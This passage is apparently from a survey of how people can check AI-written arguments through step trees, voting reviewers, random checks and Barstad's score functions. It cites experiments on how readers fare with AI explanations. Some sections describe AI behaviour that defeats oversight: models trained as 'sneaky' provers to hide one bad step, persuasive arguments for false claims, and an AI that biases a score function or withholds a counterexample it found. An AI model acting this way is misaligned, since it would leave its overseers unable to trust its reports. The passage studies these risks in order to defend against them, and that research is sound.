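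Splitting also made some true claims harder to support. One reviewer spent a paragraph describing the small humiliations that a film's main character suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole shows that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence does. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the twelve false rejections. A tree builder who has to support a conclusion with short extracts will struggle whenever the evidence is cumulative.

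Vague wording caused many of the other errors. In five of the false rejections and three of the false acceptances, the researchers decided on a second look that the claim wasn't clearly true or false. So the judges may have been somewhat better than the counts suggest.

A precise specification removes most of the vagueness, since "no position up to mid holds the key" means the same to everyone who knows the terms, but premises or context can still be missing. The China example suggests asking reviewers more specifically which premise supports each part of the conclusion. Cleanroom reviewers had fixed questions of this sort, whereas the film-review judges had one open question about how likely the conclusion was. The two tasks differed too much for these results to show how much the fixed questions helped.

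### The case that people split hard problems badly

Some alignment researchers think that factored cognition has a deeper problem than poor wording. Their main evidence is that businesses are, in their view, mostly bad at dividing difficult work into independent pieces, despite having strong reasons to do it. For example, a business owner who is also a trained lawyer would usually end up with a better contract than an owner and a lawyer who each know only their own field. Similarly, a product designer who can code would usually do better than one who has to rely on an engineer who doesn't understand what the designer wants.

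Technical teams have a similar difficulty. Ten engineers designing a complicated device have to keep explaining things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with the device's laser might be a different algorithm. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each couldn't replace them, because none would understand enough of the project to see that the fix belonged in another part.

A relay experiment by the organisation behind the film-review study gave this view some support. People took turns of about five minutes at a hard programming puzzle and left notes in a shared document for the next person. One participant said that most people spent their turn catching up or repeating earlier work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

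Defenders of factored cognition reply that companies achieve things no individual could, and that copies of one AI system would have no office politics and could practise a shared way of working. The critics accept that some work, such as assembly-line work, splits well, but they doubt that all work does. A method that has to split every part of a hard problem fails if even one important part can't be split.

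Missing context is less of a problem for step trees than for the relay, because checking a finished argument takes less shared context than solving the problem. People in the relay had to work out what the others had been trying to do, decide what to try next, and write notes a stranger could use. The reviewer of step 8 in the binary search only has to decide whether one line of code preserves an invariant the AI has already found. If the best fix for one part of the program lies in another, the AI can make it before review starts.

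This answers the relay experiment well, but it doesn't deal with the contract. Someone still has to turn what the owner wants into a specification, and splitting the proof into steps doesn't help with that. The film reviews also show that a reviewer can lack context even when the argument is finished. The people who wrote those trees had read everything, but the judges still accepted claims that more context would have ruled out. Whoever writes the tree, rather than the group, now has to decide what each person needs to know. An AI that has made a mistake while writing the tree may leave out the fact that would expose it.

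### When the AI's explanation is wrong

People made the film-review trees. An AI writes more fluently than most people and can produce a plausible reason for nearly anything, which could make its bad steps harder to spot. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested how readers handle explanations written by an AI. Eighty people each judged whether twenty claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were true. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw the claim with a short paragraph in which GPT-3.5 gave a verdict and its reasons.

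The passages raised accuracy from 59 per cent to 73 per cent, and the explanations raised it to 74 per cent. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages. These averages don't show how accurate people were when the model was wrong.

| What readers saw | Readers correct when the AI's verdict was right | Readers correct when the AI's verdict was wrong |
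|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| AI-written cases for and against | 73% | 56% |

Readers of the explanation accepted a wrong verdict 65 per cent of the time and would have done better with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests nothing made them slow down. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a source, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

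GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for 78 per cent of the claims. People who read the explanations and spent a minute checking were, on average, slightly less accurate than they would have been if they had simply copied the verdicts.

When readers did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in about 41 per cent of cases, was that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. Readers can catch a contradiction like this from the text alone, but not an invented fact. When asked to defend a false claim about Joe Torre, a baseball manager, the model stated that he ranked third for career wins, although he ranked fifth. Reviewers can't catch an invented fact in a leaf of a step tree either, unless they can see the record the leaf comes from.

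With both the explanation and the passages, readers took slightly longer than with the passages alone and still did worse on the claims that the model got wrong. There were so few readers that the difference in accuracy could be chance. Seeing a verdict first may make people read the evidence less critically. It would be safer to show reviewers the evidence for a leaf before the AI's conclusion.

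These figures are out of date as a measure of AI, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and current models would get far more of these claims right. But a reviewer still has to catch the remaining mistakes, and better models may make those more convincing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence of how persuasive a wrong argument can be. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Several frontier models raised belief substantially as well as lowering it. Participants trusted AI more after a model had argued for the conspiracy than after one had argued against it.

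A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and arguing against a conspiracy produced large changes of mind more often than arguing for one, so the truth did have some advantages. But Costello and colleagues measured what people believed after a conversation and didn't ask them to find a faulty step. Their results show that people's trust is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound, but not how well a reviewer with a narrow question and fixed premises would resist a persuasive argument.

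### What criticism adds

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws. They also cite evidence that interfaces that make people stop and think reduce over-reliance on AI more than explanations alone do.

For the last row of the table above, Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue both sides of each claim. Readers' accuracy rose from 35 to 56 per cent on claims where the model's single verdict had been wrong, but fell from 87 to 73 per cent where it had been right, because the model could also write a convincing case for the wrong side. Since the model was right most of the time, two-sided arguments would lower overall accuracy. They could still be useful to someone who cares mainly about false acceptances, as in the medical-device example. But readers given the Wikipedia passages did about as well on the claims the model got wrong,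 and slightly better on the rest.

### Training a model to write for its checkers

An AI can also learn to write arguments that people judge more accurately. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family to do this on school-level maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It got better at maths, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable. Paid contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on.

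The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. In each round, the checker learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model then earned rewards for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next round's checker trained on solutions from both roles.

Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the ones the model wrote before this training, and more of the solutions were correct. The model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for the reader. An AI does this when it builds a step tree for a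 finished program.

Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound, with a single bad part. In one example, the model translated the problem into the wrong equation and then solved that equation correctly. The contractors seemed to find these later solutions harder to judge, although the researchers warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A reader in a hurry can easily miss one bad line among many good ones. Step-by-step checking ought to help most here, because somebody has to judge the bad line on its own. The experiment didn't test this, since the contractors always judged whole solutions.

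The method also needs training problems with known answers and a checker of suitable size. Checkers with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the solver's computing power worked well. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the solver led to solutions that people found hard to judge. Writing for a small model also helped people, which is encouraging, but the problems were school maths, which is very different from a proof about shared memory.

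### How big a step should be

Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the reviewer sees less of the context around each one. Fang, Zhang and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Graph of Verification*, using language models as the checkers. They didn't test people, so their results can suggest what to try with human reviewers but can't establish what works for them.

Their simpler task was a triangle of sums. It starts with a row of four-digit numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row, and continues until one number is left. Half the triangles contained one wrong digit. A model checked either the whole triangle at once or one addition at a time, seeing only the two numbers that went into it. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. They combine the share of correct triangles it accepted with the share of faulty ones in which it found the first error.

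| Numbers in the first row | Additions | Score, whole triangle at once | Score, one addition at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

Splitting made little difference for six additions but a very large one for fifteen. In the whole-triangle condition, the prompt told the model to examine every equation, and its output looked as if it had, but it still missed errors. People who read a long calculation in one go may well miss errors too, though for different reasons, such as tiring and skimming.

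Fang and colleagues had models check maths solutions written in ordinary prose one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs visible. They argue that splitting prose into single inferences is fragile, because software can misidentify which earlier statements each inference depends on. On olympiad-level problems, the paragraph method raised the share of faulty solutions in which Qwen2.5-72B found the first error from 33.7 to 49.4 per cent, but lowered the share of correct solutions it passed from 88.5 to 84.0 per cent. For Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, the share of correct solutions passed fell from 90.0 to 64.6 per cent. Checking smaller pieces made the models better at finding errors but also more likely to reject correct work, much as the film-review judges caught nearly every false claim but rejected many true ones.

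Checking by paragraph also beat an existing method that gives the checker one inference and only the premises it seems to need. On a set of advanced maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 75.2 with paragraphs and 66.5 with the narrower method. But the methods differ in both step size and how much earlier text the checker sees, so either could explain the gap. The researchers never varied only the step size on the same problems. Still, the results fit the idea that a step can be too small when its premises are hard to separate from the surrounding text.

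The film-review errors also suggest that steps can be either too large or too small. Eight of the nine false acceptances involved steps that were too complex for the judges, which calls for smaller steps. The "slumming brats" error happened because the judges saw too little of the review. It is easier to keep steps small in a tree for code, because the invariant and the specification give most of the context in a few lines. An argument about what a reviewer meant, or whether a policy is fair, probably needs larger steps.

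Steps don't have to be the same size for every reader. In the scheme Zhang and colleagues propose, a reviewer starts with a high-level argument and can question a premise, ask for support for an inference, or suggest a counterexample. An expert might accept a paragraph that a beginner would want split into six steps. This saves reading only if people ask for detail where the argument is weak, and the judges who overlooked the gap in the China argument would have had no reason to ask.

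## How errors and effort add up over many checks

Smaller steps also mean more steps, and reviewers can make a mistake at any of them. The two kinds of mistake add up very differently as the tree grows.

### One faulty step among two hundred

Suppose an AI submits a 200-step justification for a false claim. At least one step must be faulty, and there may be only one if the AI rarely makes mistakes or is trying to hide the fault. Reviewers check each step once. They miss a fault 10 per cent of the time, wrongly reject a sound step 2 per cent of the time, and err independently of each other. These error rates are invented and probably too low. Ought's film-review judges rejected 14 of 24 true claims, which implies that they rejected nearly a fifth of sound steps if every step was equally likely to be wrongly rejected.

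If one step in a tree of 200 is faulty, only the person who checks that step can find the fault. If that person misses 10 per cent of faults, this one has a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed, however many steps the tree has.

False alarms do add up. A sound tree of 200 steps passes only if the reviewers accept every step. If they wrongly reject 2 per cent of sound steps, the chance of that is 0.98^200, or 1.8 per cent. *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation for chains of AI reasoning that also works here: if each of k steps goes wrong with probability ε, the chain succeeds with probability of about e^(−kε). Here kε is 4, and e^(−4) is 1.8 per cent. Even a sound tree of 35 steps would fail about half the time. For nine in ten sound 200-step trees to pass, reviewers could wrongly reject only about one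 sound step in 1,900.

The false alarms also mean that only 0.18 per cent of trees with a real fault pass, but hardly any sound trees pass either. If someone rechecks the rejected steps and clears the false alarms, the faults that reviewers missed do not get a second look, and false acceptance rises back to 10 per cent. The miss rate for a single step is therefore the safer figure to plan with.

### Asking more than one reviewer

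One remedy is to have three people judge each step and go with the majority. A fault then gets through only if at least two of them miss it. If each person misses it with probability a, the majority misses it with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a). This formula appears in work by Schulman (2003) on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, a problem that John von Neumann had studied in the same way. If each person misses 10 per cent of faults, the majority misses 2.8 per cent. The false-alarm rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.12 per cent, so a sound tree passes 79 per cent of the time. This takes 600 checks instead of 200.

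Assigning a fixed number of reviewers to every step wastes effort, because most steps don't need a third opinion. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a better rule, collecting votes from language models until one answer led by k votes. If a single vote is right with probability p and there are only two possible answers, the right one wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). The table applies this rule to the 200-step tree.

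| Rule for each step | Average number of checks for a sound tree | Chance of missing the fault | Chance that a sound tree passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 10% | 1.8% |
| Majority of three | 600 | 2.8% | 79% |
| Until one verdict leads by two | 416 | 1.2% | 92% |
| Until one verdict leads by three | 625 | 0.14% | 99.8% |

Checking a step until one verdict leads by two votes produces fewer errors than taking the majority of three votes. It also uses about a third fewer checks, because two reviewers settle most steps and only disputed steps need more.

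The lead required also grows very slowly with the number of steps. With a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, a sound 200-step tree needs a lead of two to pass at least nine times in ten, and a sound million-step tree needs a lead of five. The number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tried the rule on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy and the current position and chose one move at a time. Each move was accepted once it had a three-vote lead. The model solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. This supports the arithmetic but is little evidence about human reviewers, because the model was choosing moves rather than judging someone else's.

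Testing a step on examples reduces errors much more slowly than voting does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing each part of a computation on randomly drawn inputs. Suppose there are 200 parts, with one proposed version of each. By their formula, it takes about 66,000 inputs to be 95 per cent sure that the whole computation gives wrong answers on no more than 5 per cent of inputs. A machine can run that many tests if it has a way to tell whether each output is right. Somebody also has to confirm that the parts, if correct, combine to give the right answer, which the formula assumes.

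### Mistakes that reviewers share

All these figures assume that reviewers err independently. An average miss rate of 10 per cent could mean that each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of missing any given fault. But it could also mean that all reviewers miss the same tenth of the faults and always catch the rest, in which case adding reviewers would not catch any more faults.

Reviewers' errors are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared. Suppose 5 per cent of faults fool every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses about 5 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer then misses about 10 per cent of all faults. A majority vote of three misses 5.8 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent if all their errors were independent, and adding reviewers cannot bring that below 5 per cent.

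Voting makes a mistake more likely when most reviewers would get the step wrong. If 60 per cent of reviewers would miss a fault, a majority of three misses it 65 per cent of the time and a majority of five 68 per cent. Most readers would probably miss the false claim about an average in the binary search, at least if they weren't thinking about how large a number the computer could hold.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found the same pattern in language models using Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. The model was given the solution strategy and made each move separately, seeing only the current position. On most moves it hardly ever erred. But from n = 12 upwards, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time, so collecting more votes only confirmed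 the wrong move. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate never rose above 8 per cent on any move, which is why voting works so well there.

Even the million-move run had some shared errors. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every move, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues counted every answer, including very long and badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of these cases, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

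Pushkin and Abbé's results suggest two things to try with human reviewers. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so it may help to choose reviewers with different backgrounds. It may also help to send disputed steps to someone who can see more of the tree. When votes on a move disagreed, the researchers had o4-mini work out the next eight moves and used those longer attempts to settle the vote. This let it solve puzzles up to n = 13, whereas choosing each move in isolation failed beyond n = 11. But this extra check would not happen if all the votes or reviewers agreed on the same wrong answer.

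Engineers who estimate human error allow for this dependence. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe a standard method that rates how much one person's error raises the chance of the next, on a five-level scale from zero to complete dependence. The level matters a great deal for step trees. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of all faults, both miss the same 1 per cent when their errors are independent, but the same 5 per cent when the second misses half of the faults that the first missed.

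### When any check might expose a false claim

In the 200-step tree, 199 of the checks have no chance of finding the fault. Zhang and colleagues study a different kind of review, in which every check that counts has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers. A reviewer can arrange this, for example, by drawing each requirement at random from a complete list. In this kind of review, more checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim.

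Their model uses three numbers:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer when the claim is true, such as citing the right records.

If the claim is false, a check fails whenever the person carries it out correctly and it exposes the problem. The chance of that is at least c(1 − q), so the claim passes with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q). This assumes the worst about botched checks, namely that a false claim always passes them. A true claim is certain to pass if the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly, which happens with a probability of at least ac. A single failed check ends the review, so over n checks the probabilities multiply:

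- A false claim passes all n checks with a probability of at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ.
- A true claim passes all n checks with a probability of at least (ac)ⁿ.

Both numbers fall as n grows, so the limit on false acceptances sets the minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets the maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, q is 20 per cent, the AI always answers adequately, and c starts at 98.5 per cent and drops by 0.1 points with each check as the reviewer tires. The review may accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and reject at most 20 per cent of true ones. One check isn't enough, because a false claim could pass it up to 21 per cent of the time. With two checks, this falls to 4.5 per cent. A true claim passes eleven checks at least 80 per cent of the time, but with twelve the guarantee drops to 78 per cent. Any review of two to eleven checks therefore meets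 both limits. If the checks are less reliable, the minimum can exceed the maximum, and then the bounds can't guarantee both limits at any length.

The reviewer doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance. Zhang and colleagues also have the reviewer keep a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by 1 − c(1 − q), and a failed check sets it to 0. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 20, which keeps false acceptances to 5 per cent. If a false claim has at most an even chance of passing each check, the score doubles with each pass, so five passes are enough. The average score for a false claim never rises above 1, because the losses from failed checks cancel out the gains from passed ones. If more than one false claim in twenty reached a score of 20, that average would exceed 1. The argument still works if the AI adapts its answers as it goes along.

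The multiplication doesn't require independent checks, but q, c and a must hold at every point in the review, whatever has happened so far. This is demanding for c, which must hold even if the AI's answers are accurate but laid out in a way that makes mistakes more likely, so an average success rate from an experiment wouldn't be enough. Shared blind spots still matter because they lower c for some checks.

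The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. Suppose an AI can revise its argument after every rejection, and each new version contains a new fault that reviewers miss 10 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 41 per cent. If reviewers wait for a lead of two votes, they miss each fault only 1.2 per cent of the time, and the chance over five versions falls to 6 per cent. Revisions greatly help an honest AI with a true claim, but whoever sets the error limits has to decide how many attempts to allow.

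### When small checks beat one whole check

A single check of the whole claim has its own values of q and c. It might be exact, so that q is 0, but it might also be so demanding that people often carry it out wrongly. To compare it with a series of small checks that share the same total effort, Zhang and colleagues assume that

c = f × e^(−ℓ/r)

where f is at most 1 and rises with effort and expertise. The load, ℓ, measures how much the person has to read and keep in mind, including context. The number r is larger for experts, so a heavy load does them less harm.

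Splitting the check spreads the same effort more thinly, and it also means that several checks have to go right instead of one. The person is more likely to get all n small checks right than the whole check only if

ℓ(whole) − (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) > r × ln[ f(whole) / (f₁ × … × fₙ) ]

The left side is the load that splitting removes, and the right side is the effort it adds. If the small checks together require nearly as much reading as the whole check, because each involves learning a separate context, splitting can't reduce the total effort.

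In the main example, an AI claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C, where a matrix is a grid of numbers. A person with an arithmetic tool can redo the multiplication and compare the results. A quicker test, due to Rusins Freivalds, starts with a random list of zeros and ones. The person multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and checks whether multiplying C by the same list gives the same answer.

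Suppose the correct product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), and the AI claims (3, 2) and (7, 5). With the list (0, 1), the correct product gives 2 and 4 but the AI's matrix gives 2 and 5, which exposes the error. With the list (1, 0), both give 3 and 7, so the error goes unnoticed. Half of the four possible lists expose it, and the test has at least this chance of exposing any error, however small, so q is one half. This is because switching the digit that multiplies a wrong entry between 0 and 1 adds or removes that entry, so the two matrices can't give the same answer both times.

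Zhang and colleagues compare one exact multiplication of two 20-by-20 matrices with five of these tests. The targets are to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones.

| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

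The exact multiplication misses the first target because, in the model, the person gets it wrong 6.2 per cent of the time. Five is the only number of tests that works, because four could let through 6.5 per cent of false claims and six could reject more than 10 per cent of true ones.

The result depends heavily on numbers that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration. They gave the exact multiplication a load of 0.20 and the five tests loads of 0.010 to 0.014. If the multiplication's load is 0.10 instead, it accepts at most 3.4 per cent of false claims and at least 96.6 per cent of true ones. It then meets both targets and has a better guarantee for true claims than the five tests. A load of 0.10 isn't obviously less realistic than 0.20. The multiplication takes 15,600 arithmetic operations, and the five tests take 11,700 between them. If load were proportional to the number of operations,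 the multiplication would have a load of about 0.08. The true load may be higher because a person may find one long calculation harder to keep track of, but someone would have to measure that.

Splitting the effort also doesn't lower f in this example. The model caps f at 99.5 per cent, and both the whole check and the small ones reach that cap, even though each small check gets only a fifth of the effort. A tired or hurried reviewer might not reach it.

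Each small check has to be right at least 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the multiplication, because a true claim has to pass all five small checks. The assumed figures are just above 99 per cent. At 98.5 per cent, the five checks would be guaranteed to accept only 88 per cent of true claims, which misses the target.

The q of one half follows from algebra, but a, c and the loads are assumptions, since Zhang and colleagues tested no people. They ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without set checks or a required score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 47 wrong first answers and 101 of its 151 right ones. On multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers and 24 of 96 right ones, so it was no more likely to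 accept a right answer than a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questioner may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the difficult claims. A human reviewer could easily lack that knowledge too.

### Drawing requirements at random

The timetable shows how weak random checks can be when a fault is confined to one place. Ten sessions give 100 requirements, one for each session's availability and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, which must not clash over a room or a speaker. Suppose exactly one requirement fails. A random draw has a 1 per cent chance of picking it, and if the organiser carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly, each draw has a 0.9 per cent chance of exposing the fault. The timetable would have to pass 332 checks to bring the chance of false acceptance down to 5 per cent.

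Checking the list in order is much better than drawing requirements at random. Two passes take 200 checks and miss the clash 1 per cent of the time, as long as the second check of each requirement is as reliable as the first. Random draws often repeat requirements that the organiser has already checked. After 332 draws, there is still a 3.6 per cent chance that the organiser has not checked the faulty one.

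An organiser might prefer to aim most checks at entries that look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random. The calculation assumes that only the random checks can expose a clash, because the chosen ones have no guaranteed chance of doing so. If a fifth of the checks are random, the timetable has to pass 1,663 in total. With time for only 20, the score would rise from 1 to about 1.04, far below the 20 needed to accept, so the organiser would reject every timetable, even a correct one.

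False rejections make reviews this long impractical anyway. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90 per cent of the time and wants to accept at least 80 per cent of sound timetables, the bounds allow no more than two checks, but the other target requires at least 332. The two-check limit is pessimistic because it assumes that any mistaken check of a sound timetable leads to rejection. But even with the 2 per cent false-alarm rate from the 200-step tree, a sound timetable would pass all 332 checks only about once in 800 attempts. For the bounds to meet both targets, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 1,300 checks.

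Random checks work better when a false claim must be wrong in many places. If the claim is that more than 90 of the 100 requirements hold, then at least ten fail whenever it is false, and 32 passed checks are enough. The matrix test needs only five because multiplying by a random list makes half of all possible tests fail even if only one entry is wrong. Errors in ordinary programs and arguments seldom spread this way, and a bad inference at step 137 affects only the check of step 137. The organiser would need far fewer checks if someone who wanted the timetable to fail could point out the clash.

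## Replacing most human checks with predicted ones

Checking a tree of two hundred steps takes a lot of human time if several people judge each step. Tor Økland Barstad, a programmer who writes about AI alignment, proposes having software predict most of these judgments. One AI writes the justification, other systems predict how people would answer questions about each step, and a formula called a score function combines the predictions. People would review a small fraction of the steps, or none. The proposal is meant for future AI systems that are far more capable than people and may not aim to tell the truth. Barstad's arguments support it, but there is no experimental evidence for it.

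### What the AI has to write

Barstad calls the justification an argument network. It is like a step tree, except that one step can support several conclusions and one conclusion can have several independent justifications. Each inference comes with a reason why its conclusion follows from its premises. The AI marks every place where one step's conclusion becomes another's premise, and every place where two steps use a term in the same sense, so that software can follow the connections. The wording also has to make clear what each pronoun refers to.

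In the strictest version, every step has to fit one of a short list of templates, whose wording is fixed except for a few blanks. One of Barstad's examples has blanks for a thing and two categories: the thing belongs to the first category, everything in the first category belongs to the second, so the thing belongs to the second. Filling in Socrates, human and mortal gives the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal.

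A template for addition in a program could have one blank for the largest possible result and another for the largest number the variable can hold. Whoever wrote the argument tree for binary search would then have had to fill in both blanks for low + high, and would probably have noticed that the sum could overflow. Barstad wants as few templates as possible, each leaving little freedom in how to present an argument, and none made for one narrow topic.

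### From predicted answers to a score

The predictor has to predict more than whether people would agree with a step. Barstad also suggests asking whether the argument relies on an assumption missing from its list, whether it contains only one inference, and whether any term could still mean two different things. People could also say how confident they are, for instance that they expect to be wrong at most one time in a hundred when they feel this sure.

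The question about missing assumptions is meant to catch the mistake that Ought's film-review judges made most often. A direct question might have helped them, although people can overlook a gap even when asked to look for one.

A step scores well if the predictor forecasts with high certainty that people will confidently accept it. The score function can give extra weight to people who are hard to fool. Barstad would identify them by predicting how easily an AI could get each person to accept two contradictory claims. Small differences in their answers can matter. For example, if fewer than one in a thousand of them reject a typical step, a step that one in a hundred reject deserves a closer look.

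The score also depends on how the steps fit together. Barstad suggests giving each step a probability of being wrong, then running many simulations in which software removes steps at random according to those probabilities and checks whether the remaining ones still lead to the conclusion. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a single line of five steps stays intact in 90 per cent of simulations. If two separate lines of five steps lead to the conclusion, at least one stays intact in 99 per cent of simulations, or 97 per cent if the lines share one step. The simulation also has to allow for steps that tend to fail together, such as those that make the same inference in slightly different words.

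### Approving a rule once

Some steps don't need a prediction, because people can approve a rule of inference and a program can then confirm that each step applies it correctly. Hoare's assignment rule is a good candidate, because someone who accepts it has no reason to judge every assignment in a program separately.

Suppose a network has 10,000 steps but uses only twelve rules. If twenty people study each rule for half an hour, the review takes 120 hours. If two people spend five minutes on each step instead, the review takes nearly 1,700 hours. The next network can use the same rules without further review.

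A mistake in a rule does more damage than a mistake in a step, because it affects every step that uses the rule. For example, a program that used the rule "The average of two numbers lies between them", which sounds harmless, would approve the false step 10 in every binary search. So a rule should have many more reviewers than a single step. The steps also have to be precise enough for a program to match them to a rule, as they are in formal proofs. This is realistic for code and mathematics but not for most arguments about film reviews.

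### Arguing both sides

An AI trying to get a high score will use a misleading argument if it scores better than an honest one. Barstad's main safeguard is to have AIs build the best network they can for a claim and another for its negation. If both get high scores, the score function has what Barstad calls wiggle room, and a high score is not a good reason to believe a claim.

Take the claim that the original Java binary search gives a correct answer for every sorted array. One AI submits the ten-step tree. The predictor expects people to accept every step, including the false one about the average, so the network scores well. A second AI argues that the function sometimes fails:

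1. Take a sorted array of 1.5 billion values in which only the last one equals the key. The second pass starts with low at 750,000,000 and high at 1,499,999,999.
2. Their sum is larger than an `int` can hold, so Java stores a negative number instead.
3. Half of that number is a negative position, and Java stops with an error when the program looks there.
4. So there is a sorted array for which the function gives no answer.

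People who know how Java stores numbers would accept these steps too. Both networks score well, so at least one contains a mistake that reviewers would miss. The test has exposed the problem even though nobody noticed anything wrong with step 10. It shows that the score function is too lenient, but not which network is at fault. The people running the system could then require a separate step for each calculation, showing that the result fits.

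| What the score function requires | Code | High score possible for "always correct"? | High score possible for "sometimes fails"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted agreement | Original | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted agreement, and a step showing that each result fits | Original | No | Yes |
| Predicted agreement, and a step showing that each result fits | Repaired | Yes | No |

The test works only if the second AI finds the array that breaks the function. People failed to find it for about nine years, and an AI might also fail, or might find it and not report it. The scheme needs AIs that try as hard as they can on both sides of every question, and Barstad leaves open how to guarantee that.

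A score function that rejects everything has no wiggle room but is useless. Barstad therefore also measures its reach, the range of questions for which an AI can get a high score for at least one answer. Stricter rules tend to reduce both wiggle room and reach. Barstad suggests that it may be possible to keep wiggle room low for mathematics and computer science but not for subjects with vaguer terms.

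Barstad also wants AIs to help write the score function. An AI could cheat by proposing a function that favours the conclusions it wants. Barstad's example is P = NP, the unresolved claim that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. An AI that wanted people to believe this could include a question about whether a step concludes that P ≠ NP, and deduct points if people would answer yes. People can make such cheating harder by supplying a fixed list of questions, limiting the length of the function's code, and hiding the subject of the argument from the part of the code that calculates the score.

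*Tor Økland Barstad's Shortform* proposes a way for AIs to test whether these limits are strict enough. They collect every network that at least one allowed score function rates highly, then look for contradictions between the networks' conclusions. If an AI can still slip in a bias, some of those conclusions will contradict each other.

### Certifying code without a step for every line

A network that explained every line of a large program would be enormous. Barstad's solution is to have the AI write a second, simpler program, argue that people can trust that program's output, and then run it. For example, an AI could convince people of Pythagoras's theorem by writing a program that proves theorems and arguing that the program works, rather than by explaining a proof.

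The same approach could cover many lines of ordinary code at once. Suppose an AI has written 50,000 lines and claims that no addition in them ever produces a number too large to store. The AI writes a 500-line checker that works out the smallest and largest value each variable can have and reports any addition it can't show to be safe. The network contains the argument that if the checker reports nothing, every addition is safe. A computer then runs the checker on the 50,000 lines.

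At the binary search's rate of about one step per line, the network needs 500 steps instead of 50,000, and that number stays the same if the main program doubles in length. The checker will probably report some safe additions because it can't determine that they are safe. The AI can rewrite those lines in a form the checker can handle, or justify them with ordinary steps.

Sometimes the main program needs no justification. A few lines of code can compare every pair of sessions in a timetable and report any clash. People who trust those lines can use any timetable that passes, however complicated the software that produced it. They have to run the checker on every new timetable, but that takes almost no time.

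How much this saves depends on the claim. The checker for additions can't establish that a search function returns the right position, so that claim would need a second checker or a set of ordinary steps. Many claims people care about, such as that a program is pleasant to use, have no simple checker.

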